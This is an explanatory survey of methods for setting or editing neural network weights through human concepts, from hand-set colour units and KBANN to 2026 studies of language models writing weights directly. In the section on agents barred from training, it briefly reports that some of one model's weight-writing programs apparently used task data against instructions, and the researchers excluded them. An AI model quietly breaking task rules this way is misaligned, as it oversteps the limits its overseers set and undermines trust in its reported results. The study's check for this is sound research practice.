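# Editing and specifying neural network weights through human concepts

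## Weights, concepts and what counts as a successful edit

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps, called layers. An image classifier, for example, takes the colour values of a photograph's pixels and returns a score for each label it knows, such as "tomato" or "lemon". The result depends on the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. Normally an automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, chooses the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the right answers.

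Editing weights through human concepts means deliberately choosing or changing some of a network's weights so that it uses a property a person can name and recognise, such as "red", "striped" or "on snow". The idea appeals most to people who know a field but do not train networks. For example, a fruit grower can say that ripe tomatoes are red, and would like that statement to replace some of the labelled photographs needed for training.

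### A red detector, by hand

A layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list of weights b (the biases), and applies a simple function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

h′ = ReLU(Wh + b)

Each entry of h′ is the output of one unit, called an activation. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

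A single unit with hand-set weights can separate red from yellow and white. It reads one pixel, whose red, green and blue channels R, G and B run from 0 to 1. Its weights are 1, −1 and −1 and its bias is −0.3, so it computes ReLU(R − G − B − 0.3). Pure red gives 0.7, while yellow (red plus green) and white both give 0. But a red object in dim light, at (0.25, 0.02, 0.02), also gives 0, because the sum inside the ReLU is −0.09. The table shows two attempts to fix this.

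| Pixel (R, G, B) | R − G − B − 0.3 | R − G − B − 0.1 | R − 2G − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red object, dim light (0.25, 0.02, 0.02) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Brown wood (0.5, 0.3, 0.05) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Red hair (0.6, 0.3, 0.15) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| White wall under a red lamp (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

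With a weaker bias, the formula accepts the dim object but also accepts brown wood. Dropping the bias and doubling the penalty on green and blue works better, since the answer no longer depends on how bright the light is. All three formulas get the white wall wrong, and no formula on one pixel can distinguish it from a red card in daylight, which can produce exactly the same three numbers. People tell them apart by looking at the rest of the scene. They also call hair red when a paint shop would not use that name for the color. So a person can set weights directly, but a formula on one pixel does not fully capture what people mean by "red".

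### What training does instead

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares weights to knobs. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the outputs are; an optimiser then turns the knobs. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight w it works out how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

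w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Feed the first red unit a pure red pixel and ask for an output of 1. The unit gives 0.7, so the squared error is 0.09, and the slope of the loss is −0.6 for both the bias and the red weight. With η = 0.1 the bias moves from −0.3 to −0.24, the red weight from 1 to 1.06, and the output rises to 0.82.

The green and blue weights do not change, because a pure red pixel has no green or blue for them to multiply. Pure red pixels alone, however many, cannot teach this unit that yellow is not red; it needs a labeled yellow pixel. The person who typed −1 for the green weight needed no such example, which is the basic reason to expect that an edit could reduce the amount of training data needed.

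### Why inner layers are harder

The red unit was easy to write because its inputs had names. Named inputs also explain much of a result that drew attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could tell which game a small network played from a list of its 17,253 weights. Goedecke (2026) replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that a few lines of Python turn the first layer into a recognisable map of the board. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks on games of their own choosing. For Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but missed that the "do nothing" action whacks the mole.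 The first layer shows positions, but mostly not what the network does with them.

Weights between inner layers connect units that have no names. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares reading them to reading a compiled program, in which every instruction is visible but the variables are unnamed. Researchers can print all of these weights, but it is hard to find out what the connected units stand for.

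A unit's position in its layer also doesn't show which concept it responds to. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orderings. If unit 17 responds to red in one network, there is no reason to expect unit 17 to do the same in another, even if both networks have the same architecture and training data.

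A concept may also correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is a fixed mixture of many units along which inputs with and without the concept differ. In the red detector, for example, (1, −1, −1) is a direction in the space of pixels, and the unit measures how far a pixel lies along it. Similarly, in an inner layer, multiplying each activation by the matching entry of a concept direction v and adding the results gives a score for the concept. If v has only one nonzero entry, the direction corresponds to a single unit.

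The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally store concepts as directions. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) assume only that approximate directions are common and stable enough to work with, not that the hypothesis holds for every concept and layer. Editing weights requires about the same assumption. However, directions can overlap when a layer holds more concepts than it has units (superposition), so changing one concept disturbs others.

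### Routes from a concept to a weight

If the fruit grower wants a classifier to use redness, they can go about it in six ways, which differ in how much of the network they have to understand.

- Write every weight from a specification, as with the red unit. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models did this for unpublished games. The weights they wrote from the game's source code did better on new levels than weights the same network learned from the few levels the writers saw, because the code contains rules that those levels do not reveal.
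- Set the starting weights, or decide which connections exist, and train the rest. Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, had a language model write a program that filled 97% of another model's stored weights with statistics from a body of text. Gradient descent trained the remainder.
- Use a model with named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties such as "red" and "round" and computes its answer from those alone, so a person who changes the weight between "red" and "tomato" knows what stands at both ends.
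- Edit one layer of a network that has already been through training. This requires finding where the network keeps the concept. Such methods spare the network retraining, but as *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) points out, well-known ones still use gradients to choose the output they want the edited layer to give.
- Describe the change in words and have a language model make it. Takehi and colleagues named this weight-space programming: the language model reads, writes or edits the other network's weights without gradient-based training.
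- Leave the weights to training, and teach the concept through labelled examples or corrections.

### Changing weights and steering activations

A related technique, steering, leaves the weights as they are and changes activations while the network runs. Software adds a vector v, scaled by a strength m, to the output of a layer:

h′ = Wh + b + mv

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Steering Works* that this is the same as replacing the bias b with b + mv. In the red unit, adding 0.2 to the sum before ReLU gives exactly the second formula in the table, including its result for brown wood.

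Steering and weight editing can involve identical arithmetic, but they differ in use. Steering ends when the software stops adding the vector, but an edit to the weights stays in every later copy of the network and takes effect without extra code. Edits can also be more selective. A fixed steering vector adds the same amount for every input, whereas a change ΔW to the weight table adds ΔW·h, which depends on the input. For example, raising the green weight of the red unit from −1 to −0.8 increases the sum by 0.2 for a yellow pixel and doesn't change it for a pure red one.

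Ostermann and colleagues class steering as a separate way of adapting a model, partly because it is easy to reverse. Xu and colleagues put it in one family with weight changes, and their measurements give some support to that view. They applied steering and weight changes to two language models of 7 and 9 billion parameters and varied the strength m. With both techniques, the pull towards the target concept grew roughly in proportion to m at first and then levelled off, while the ability to produce coherent text that did the task was highest near m = 0 and fell as the change grew stronger.

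### Four standards for an edit

Suppose a classifier f₀ fails to recognise the tomato in a dim photograph xₑ, and somebody edits f₀ to produce a classifier fₑ that should answer yₑ, "tomato". *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the first three of the standards for a successful edit.

- The edit works: fₑ(xₑ) = yₑ.
- It generalises: fₑ(x) = yₑ for every x in N(xₑ), the set of other inputs that ought to change in the same way.
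- It has few side effects: fₑ(x) = f₀(x) for inputs outside that set.
- It takes fewer labelled examples than training would need for the same result.

Mazzia and colleagues call the first three properties reliability, generality and locality; other researchers call them efficacy, paraphrase and specificity. The fourth property Mazzia and colleagues list is efficiency in computing time and memory. Ostermann and colleagues list compute efficiency separately from data efficiency, which concerns the number of examples needed. Someone with plenty of knowledge and few labelled photographs cares mainly about data efficiency.

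By these standards, the weaker bias in the red unit works on the dim object and generalises to similar ones, but it has a side effect on brown wood. The unit's output for red hair also rises from 0 to 0.05. Whether that counts as generalisation or as a side effect depends on what belongs in N(xₑ). No formula determines this, so the person who knows what "red" is for has to decide, preferably before seeing the results.

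Mazzia and colleagues measure side effects by drawdown, the share of its test accuracy that a network loses after an edit (1 − accuracy after ÷ accuracy before). A fall from 90% to 87.3% is a drawdown of 0.03. The measure is convenient but can hide changes that cancel out. An edit that spoils fifty correct answers and repairs fifty wrong ones has a drawdown of zero, although a hundred answers have changed. Separate figures for edited and unrelated questions are more informative. Kim stored 10,000 new facts in an editable layer attached to a language model, and reports that the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and kept 98.2% of unrelated answers unchanged.

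### Counting the examples saved

Measuring the fourth standard takes a learning curve, a plot of accuracy on new inputs against the number n of labelled training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it in terms of error:

R̄ₙ(A) = E[R(A(Sₙ))]

This is the error R on unseen data after training with method A on a set Sₙ of n examples, averaged over many draws of Sₙ. Averaging matters most when n is small, because a lucky draw of twenty photographs can make any method look good. Viering and Loog also recommend retuning the training settings at every n, since settings that suit 10,000 examples may do badly with 50. If the baseline is badly tuned, an edit will seem to save more training examples than it does.

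Accuracy can be plotted against the number of training photographs, with one curve for ordinary training and one for the same network with the edit. The horizontal gap between the curves at a given accuracy is the number of photographs the edit saves. For example, if ordinary training reaches 80% with 400 photographs and 90% with 1,000, and the edited network needs 150 and 800, the edit saves 250 photographs at 80% and 200 at 90%. The average saving over that range is 225 if both curves are straight between those points.

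An average of this kind hides any point at which one network overtakes the other. After training on 20 photographs, a network with a handwritten red unit could do better than one without it, but after 2,000 it could do worse, if training would by then have found something better than R − G − B. Further training may even destroy what somebody wrote. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* reports that a single standard training update removed most of a written network's success.

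The horizontal axis has to count every label that went into the edit. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set all the weights of a digit classifier without gradient training. But after each of its 50 attempts, the model received the network's accuracy and pattern of mistakes on 10,000 labelled images, so the method still relied on many labelled examples. Astra saw no images in the digit experiment by Goworek and colleagues, so its networks belong at n = 0.

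Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, made the full measurement for a different kind of human input. They trained a language model on classification tasks either with a new output layer or with a written prompt containing a blank, where the word that fills the blank gives the answer. They varied the training data from 10 examples to the full dataset and ran each experiment four times. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples, give or take 540. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, using the prompt was equivalent to losing about 420 examples.

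Their control experiment is the part most worth copying. They replaced meaningful answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, and nearly all of the advantage on MNLI remained, so most of the saving came from the format. The meaning of the answer words accounted for only 150 examples, with an uncertainty of 250. Anyone who credits a saving to the concept "red" needs a similar comparison, such as an edit of equal size along a random direction.

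## Writing every weight from a specification

People wrote weights by hand before anyone trained a network. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described units that output either 0 or 1, and chose the connections between them so that small networks computed logical functions. In modern notation, such a unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold θ:

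y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, and otherwise y = 0

With two inputs and both weights set to 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. A single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT. A unit with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 2 computes "red and round and not striped". Some functions, such as "exactly one of x and y", need a second layer because no single unit of this kind can compute them. This one can be built as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y).

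The inputs to these units are already concepts, though, so something else has to decide whether the object in a photograph is round.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with a family of units that respond to curves at different orientations. Roughly, a curve unit adds up the outputs of units that detect short lines running along the curve and subtracts the outputs of units that detect lines crossing it. One rule of this kind sets each weight to w = cos 2(φ − τ), where φ is the direction of the short line and τ is the direction of the curve at that point. The weight is 1 for a line along the curve and −1 for a line at right angles to it. Cammarata and colleagues used what they had learned to set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, and these responded to curves much as the learned ones did. However, they could write the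 rule only after finding it in a network that had learned it from examples.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Setting thousands of weights by hand is slow, but a compiler can do it automatically. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. RASP's instructions correspond to these two operations. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It is mainly meant to give researchers networks whose workings they already know, so they can test their methods for interpreting trained networks.

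Take a program that reads a row of fruit and reports, at each position, whether at least half of the fruit so far are red:

```
red    = fruit is cherry or tomato
so_far = all positions up to this one
share  = average of red over so_far
answer = share is at least 1/2
```

Here is a simplified version of the weights, line by line. Each position starts with four numbers, one for each kind of fruit. The number for the matching fruit is 1, and the others are 0. A feed-forward unit with weight 1 on cherry and tomato, and 0 on lemon and lime, computes the first line.

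One attention layer handles the next two lines. It gives every pair of positions i and j a score sᵢⱼ, computed from two sets of weights called queries and keys, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The sum runs over the positions up to i, since this layer ignores later ones. If all the query and key weights are 0, all the scores are 0, and each fruit up to position i gets a share of 1/i. The layer then multiplies each fruit's value of "red" by its share and adds the results, which gives the average value of "red" so far.

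For the last line, two ReLU units make a switch:

answer = ReLU(100 · share − 45) − ReLU(100 · share − 46)

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | cherry | lemon | lime | tomato |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A written network is reliable only over the range of inputs its author had in mind. This one is exact for rows of up to ten fruit. If five of the first eleven are red, the share is 0.4545 and the network outputs 0.45 instead of 0. Larger weights would make the switch sharper, so errors would start at longer rows.

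Arithmetic suits this approach because everyone agrees on the procedure. AdderBoard (Papailiopoulos, 2026) is an open challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add whole numbers. A hand-coded adder has to handle the carry, which the same kind of switch can compute. If n is the sum of two digits and the incoming carry, the outgoing carry is ReLU(n − 9) − ReLU(n − 10), and the digit to write down is n minus ten times the outgoing carry. For 9 + 8 with no incoming carry, n is 17, so the outgoing carry is 8 − 7 = 1 and the digit is 7.

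### Agents that are not allowed to train

A compiler needs a program in a formal language. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language models write the weights without such a program. They gave an agent (a language model that can edit and run files) a small transformer and an empty function for setting its weights. The agent could change the architecture, but it was not allowed to train or fit weights or download trained ones. Over 30 to 50 rounds, it wrote the weights, saw how many of 200 problems the network got right, and revised its work.

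Thirteen of the tasks were algorithmic, including multiplication, sorting and rewriting dates in a standard format. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, acting as the agent, did each task twice, and all 26 runs produced networks that scored 100% on 2,000 new problems. On average, the runs passed 99% within the first tenth of their rounds. The agent spent the remaining rounds shrinking the networks from about 3,400 weights to about 200.

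The network for the greatest common divisor uses a method of repeated subtraction that goes back to Euclid. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so the network can keep replacing the pair:

(A, B) → (|A − B|, min(A, B))

Three ReLU units are enough to replace (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) once. For example, let u₁ = ReLU(A − B), u₂ = ReLU(B − A) and u₃ = ReLU(B). Then |A − B| = u₁ + u₂ and min(A, B) = u₃ − u₂. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0). Further replacements change nothing, and the answer is 12. The agent's network repeats a block of three ReLU units 1,000 times. The pair 999 and 1 requires exactly 1,000 replacements, and the tests contained only three-digit numbers.

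A network for finding the smallest prime factor first reads a number from its digits, using attention shares proportional to 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. For 03127, the weighted average of the digits is 3127/11,111, and multiplying by 11,111 gives 3,127. The next layer has one unit for each of the 65 primes up to 316, and each unit fires only if its prime divides the number. Here the units for 53 and 59 fire. Connections between the units then suppress all but the smallest prime's, leaving only the unit for 53 active.

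Smaller models could also solve the algorithmic tasks, but they used far more weights. The smallest perfect network had a median of 166 weights with Opus 5.5, 41,600 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5. To check whether the agents had used task data to set the weights, against instructions, Mehta and colleagues reran each weight-writing program on altered data. The weights changed in none of the Opus versions they could check, but in 84 of Sonnet's 1,341, and they excluded those versions from the results.

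### Cruder rules for language

The same agents also wrote networks for four language tasks, where no known algorithm gives the right answer. On three, Opus scored well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. On the fourth, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, it scored below that baseline.

Its best network for judging whether a film review is positive has one unit for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns. Attention heads copy the preceding characters to each position so that these units can match whole words. A second attention layer flips any positive evidence that follows a negating word, and the last layer adds up the evidence. This simple rule handles "not good" but will probably misread "I expected it to be good", which contains a positive word and no negation.

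The agent wrote about 400 keyword patterns, in order of priority, to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for. "Who" at the start of a question indicates a person, for instance, and "where" indicates a place. The network classified 87.3% of new questions correctly. Its mistakes come from missing keywords and from questions in which the pattern for the wrong noun takes priority.

To find out whether people could understand these networks, Mehta and colleagues asked Opus to describe each one in at most 200 words and had a fresh session rebuild it from the description alone. The rebuilt networks scored 100% on the algorithmic tasks and lost 1.4 points on average on the language tasks. But sessions that received no description also scored 100% on the algorithmic tasks, so the accuracy proves little. Network size is better evidence. Networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74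 times as many weights as the originals, while those built without one had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the networks rebuilt from descriptions also made mistakes more like those of the originals.

### Colour filters and a fitted last layer

In Mehta and colleagues' largest experiment, an agent wrote a network that turns photographs into 9,996 numbers. A final layer uses these numbers to predict the brain activity of people looking at the photographs in a scanner. The network handles colour directly, first splitting each image into a brightness channel, a red–green channel and a blue–yellow channel. It then processes each channel with Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes in a particular direction, and centre–surround filters, which compare a small patch with the area around it.

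A red–green channel is roughly R − G, much like the hand-set red unit, but the centre–surround filter compares each point with its surroundings. Its output is about 0 for an evenly lit white wall, both under a red lamp and in daylight, and no formula that uses only one pixel could give that result. The output is also 0 in the middle of a large red wall, so the filter measures colour contrast rather than redness.

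Mehta and colleagues fitted the last layer, which the agent did not write, to recorded brain responses. For each small region of the brain, they set the weights on the 9,996 features using ridge regression, a standard method for fitting weighted sums. The agent also received a score based on brain recordings in each of the 600 rounds of its search. So the model needed a lot of data, even though its filters have names.

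On scans of four other people from a different study, the written model's predictions had a correlation of 0.443 with the measured activity in early visual areas, compared with 0.400 for the best of seven classical models. In higher visual areas, the correlations were 0.317 and 0.256. AlexNet, a trained image classifier, did no better than the written model in early areas but reached 0.391 in higher areas.

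Knowing exactly what a filter computes does not show how much the rest of the network depends on it. The colour filters, for example, were nearly dispensable. When Mehta and colleagues removed the colour-contrast features and refitted the last layer, the squared correlation fell by at most 0.5% in any of six brain areas, because other features carried much of the same information.

However, named features can expose a confounder, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but not in the world. In a similar experiment on people listening to stories, the written model's correlation rose from 0.067 to 0.104 in one round. The new features encoded only each word's position in the story. They matched a pattern, unrelated to language, that appeared at the start and end of every scan. On their own, they scored about 0.090, higher than the language model GPT-2 XL at 0.079.

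### Games, and the case for ordinary code

Takehi and colleagues went further than Mehta and colleagues in one respect, by requiring GPT-6 Astra to write all of a network's weights in a single reply, without running anything, for three miniature Atari games. They compared the written network with networks they had trained for 500 million steps using PPO, a common trial-and-error learning method. In 1,000 plays of each game, the written network averaged 517.4 points on Breakout against 25.3 for the trained one, 53.2 against 55.2 on Asterix, and 53.1 against 88.9 on Seaquest.

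Astra also wrote a network of about 1.5 million weights for 9×9 Go, this time using Python. When Astra could not run the network before handing it in, the network won 54–55% of its games against two small trained opponents and 26–43% against a trained network of its own size. When Astra could run the network 50 times and keep only the changes that increased its wins in practice games, these figures rose to 81–84% and 70–79%. Much of the stronger network's performance therefore came from feedback. Each Go result comes from a single written network, and none of the opponents was an established Go program.

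Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, accepts these scores but objects that Astra designed an ordinary program and then compiled it into weights. In Breakout the program calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. In Go it tracks, for example, which groups of stones are close to capture. Maier points out that the obvious comparison is with the same strategy written as ordinary code, which Takehi and colleagues did not test.

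Goworek and colleagues made a similar comparison at the Alan Turing Institute. They asked several models to write a strategy for the same games, either as a Python program or as weights.

| Model (2026) | Game | Score as code | Score as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Breakout | 695.7 | 456.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Asterix | 127.0 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Breakout | 580.2 | 30.9 |
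| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Asterix | 300.8 | 14.6 |

Code scored higher every time. The scores for code come from a single program per game, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences are large. The July models could already devise good strategies but mostly failed to turn them into weights, which suggests that turning strategies into weights is the new ability. The trained baseline for Breakout was weak. Goworek and colleagues cite a well-tuned PPO player that scored about 679, although that score may have been calculated differently.

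The Breakout network is a program written as weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two of its units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. Its moves don't depend on the bricks. Weights of up to 1,000 make its units act as switches, like the two ReLU units in the fruit program. Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated the weights back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

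Goworek and colleagues made up two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down, and put the source code of each in the prompt. The code was a sufficient specification for Astra to write new networks that averaged 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on these versions. Astra therefore wasn't recalling a network it had seen before.

### A tractor and thirty drones

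Steering a tractor is a practical task for which experts already have a theory. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had to set the 253 weights of a steering network, all of which started at zero. The prompt gave them the equations of the tractor's motion and suggested using control theory. They could not run code, but they received the results of up to 25 simulated tests.

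Both wrote working controllers, using 53 and 50 nonzero weights. The designs resemble what a control engineer might draw. One part of the network works out the wheel angle the tractor needs from its distance to the path, its heading and the coming curve, and another part turns the wheels towards that angle. Fable gave the strength of one connection in this loop as −11.46, and a measurement on the finished network gave −11.459.

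On 512 new simulated paths, Astra's controller had an average error of 4.9 cm and Fable's 7.0 cm. Pure pursuit, a classic formula that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead, also had an error of 7.0 cm. Training the same network for 20 million simulated steps reduced the error to 3.4 cm. A search that started from zero weights, made random changes and kept the improvements still failed on every path after 1,000 tests. A signal from the path has to pass through four layers of weights, and almost nothing reaches the output if they are all close to zero.

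All the controllers then drove a real tractor along a hillside without anyone intervening. Pure pursuit was off by 18.5 cm on average and the best trained network by 12.6 cm. Fable's design from zero had the largest error of the eight controllers, 27.8 cm. Much of the error probably came from the slope, which neither the network nor pure pursuit could correct for. The trial shows that written weights can work on a real machine, but with one session per model and one test path, it doesn't show which model writes them better. For a new tractor, the pure pursuit formula is simpler and about as good. Writing weights makes more sense where a machine already runs a neural controller, or where somebody wants a readable starting point for training.

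In *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights*, Hsu and Yen (2026) had a language model write the weights for 30 simulated drones that provide mobile phone coverage and must return to shared charging stations before their batteries run out. All four sets of weights written for the whole fleet kept every drone in the air on all three maps, including one not used to choose the weights. Five trained methods, tested on the other two maps, lost between 22.6 and 30 drones per run. However, the language model could read the simulator's rules for energy and charging, and Hsu and Yen ran each configuration only once.

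### What people recognise but cannot state

In all these successes somebody could say what the network should do, either as a procedure or as a simulator's source code. Factual knowledge also works to some extent, because people can state it one sentence at a time. In the experiments of *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, language models saw ten labelled school science questions and then built a network to answer 3,530 others, each with four options. Opus 5.5 wrote 4,288 facts, such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", and turned each one into a row kᵢ of a table with an entry for every concept it mentions. The main part of the score for an option c is:

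s_c = maxᵢ (kᵢ · q)(kᵢ · o_c)

Here q lists the concepts in the question and o_c those that appear only in the option, so a fact counts only if it shares a concept with both. The network answered 50.8% of questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The best network trained from scratch on 3,358 labelled questions reached 32.7%. Deleting one fact had very little side effect, changing about one answer in the whole test. Four rounds of revision raised the accuracy to 54.4%, but they relied on scores from further labelled questions, so that result required more than ten examples. A language model already trained on ordinary text reached 82.1% after further training on the 3,358 questions, so the list of facts evidently lacks much of what is needed to answer them.

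How to recognise things is even harder to put into words. In *Program-as-Weights (PAW)*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues name two everyday tasks that are hard to reduce to clean rules: judging whether a review is positive and telling whether a picture contains an apple. Goworek and colleagues measured the difficulty with handwritten digits, which nearly everyone can read. Astra wrote a first layer of units that detect ink in certain places, such as strokes and the insides of loops, and a second layer that compares their outputs with several imagined ways of drawing each digit.

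The three networks written from the description recognised 49.6% of the digits on average, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the description helped. But simply comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gives 82.0%, and training the same network on 60,000 images gives 96.7%. The written networks recognised most of the 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

A rule such as rejecting any tomato whose red–green value is below some limit could be written into weights exactly. Judging ripeness at a glance is harder to specify, much like reading a 9. Trained networks handle such judgments by building up many layers of features, while the networks that Mehta and colleagues wrote for their experiments have only a few stages. They still consider it an open problem how to write a deep hierarchy of features without training.

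## Building a concept in before training, and the data it saves

A grower who cannot fully define ripeness can usually describe part of it, for example that ripe tomatoes are red and have lost the green patch at the stem. The grower can build that part into the network before training, either by encoding it in the starting weights, which training can then change, or by permanently fixing some of the weights or connections. The network can learn the rest from labelled photographs. Machine learning researchers call knowledge built in either way a prior. Wrong knowledge does less harm in starting weights than in fixed weights or connections because training can correct it, but training may also erase knowledge that is right.

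### From a rule to a unit that can learn

In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, described a procedure called KBANN that turns if–then rules into a network and then trains it. The units of McCulloch and Pitts jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so KBANN uses a smooth version:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … − θ))

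The output is close to 1 when the weighted sum is well above the threshold θ, and close to 0 when it is well below. Each condition that must hold gets a weight of 4, and each condition that must not hold gets −4. If P conditions must hold, the threshold is:

θ = (P − ½) · 4

For the rule "ripe if red and not green at the stem", P is 1 and θ is 2, so the bias is −2.

| Red | Green at the stem | Weighted sum − 2 | Output |
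|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |

Towell and Shavlik chose the value 4 because it worked well in practice. Larger weights would bring the outputs closer to 0 and 1 but would take longer to undo in training.

Rules with alternatives need an extra layer. Suppose a fruit is ripe if it is red and soft, or if it is yellow and fragrant. If all four conditions fed one unit with equal weights, any threshold low enough to accept "red and soft" would also accept "red and fragrant". KBANN therefore gives each alternative its own unit and adds another unit, with weights of 4 and a threshold of 2, that responds if either of them does.

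To let the network learn what the rules leave out, KBANN then adds inputs that an expert thinks may matter, extra hidden units if the user wants them, and links with near-zero weights between all units in neighbouring layers. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Its hidden units also start out with names, much like the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, but training can change what they respond to. Towell and Shavlik describe an optional penalty on weights that move far from their starting values, but did not use it in the experiments below.

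A network built from rules starts with confident answers, some of them wrong. For example, if a variety of tomato stays green at the stem when ripe, the unit's output y is 0.12, though the label d is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the weighted sum is (y − d) · y(1 − y), which is only −0.09 here because y(1 − y) shrinks as the output approaches 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, a loss whose slope is proportional to y − d, which is −0.88 here. With a step size of 0.1, one update on this tomato changes the weights from 4 and −4 to 4.09 and −3.91, and the threshold from 2 to 1.91. The output rises to 0.15, and after ten such updates it passes 0.5.

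### Rules from biology, with 106 examples

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before a gene. They had 106 sequences of 57 letters each, half of them promoters. The rules came from the biological literature. One looks for the letters TTGACA starting 36 places before the point where the cell begins to copy the gene. As written, the rules were so strict that they rejected all 53 promoters, so their accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

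Training turned these rules into the most accurate classifier in the comparison. Each method learned from 105 sequences and classified the remaining one, and this was repeated until every sequence had been left out once. The public record of the dataset, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* by Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1987), lists 4 errors in 106 for KBANN, 8 for an ordinary network with random starting weights, 12 for a method from the biological literature, and 19 for a decision tree.

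Four sequences is a small difference, and the learning curves are better evidence that the rules saved data. Towell and Shavlik set aside 26 sequences for testing and trained on up to 80. With about 15 training examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of the error it reached with all 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to get that close to its own final error. KBANN's error was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's when examples were few, and about four points lower with all 80.

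A second task, with 3,190 examples, was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of its working copy of a gene. KBANN again needed about a third as many examples as the ordinary network to get near its final error. It had the lower error with small training sets, but with the largest set its error was two points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for this task contained too little information, or that they kept the network from finding a solution very different from the one the rules describe.

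Two control experiments on promoters help explain the advantage. When Towell and Shavlik kept KBANN's connections but made the weights random, the network did no better than an ordinary one. They also tested ordinary networks connected only to the letters that the rules mention, plus a random selection of other links. The best of these beat the fully connected network but not KBANN. So KBANN's advantage came partly from identifying the letters that matter and partly from the weights that combine them.

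Deliberately reversing 30% of the conditions in the rules made KBANN worse than a network without any rules, and removing more than about 10% of the rules eliminated its advantage. Irrelevant conditions did much less harm, and KBANN stayed ahead even with one added for every two real ones. An expert should therefore include a rule that might be useful, but leave out one that is probably false.

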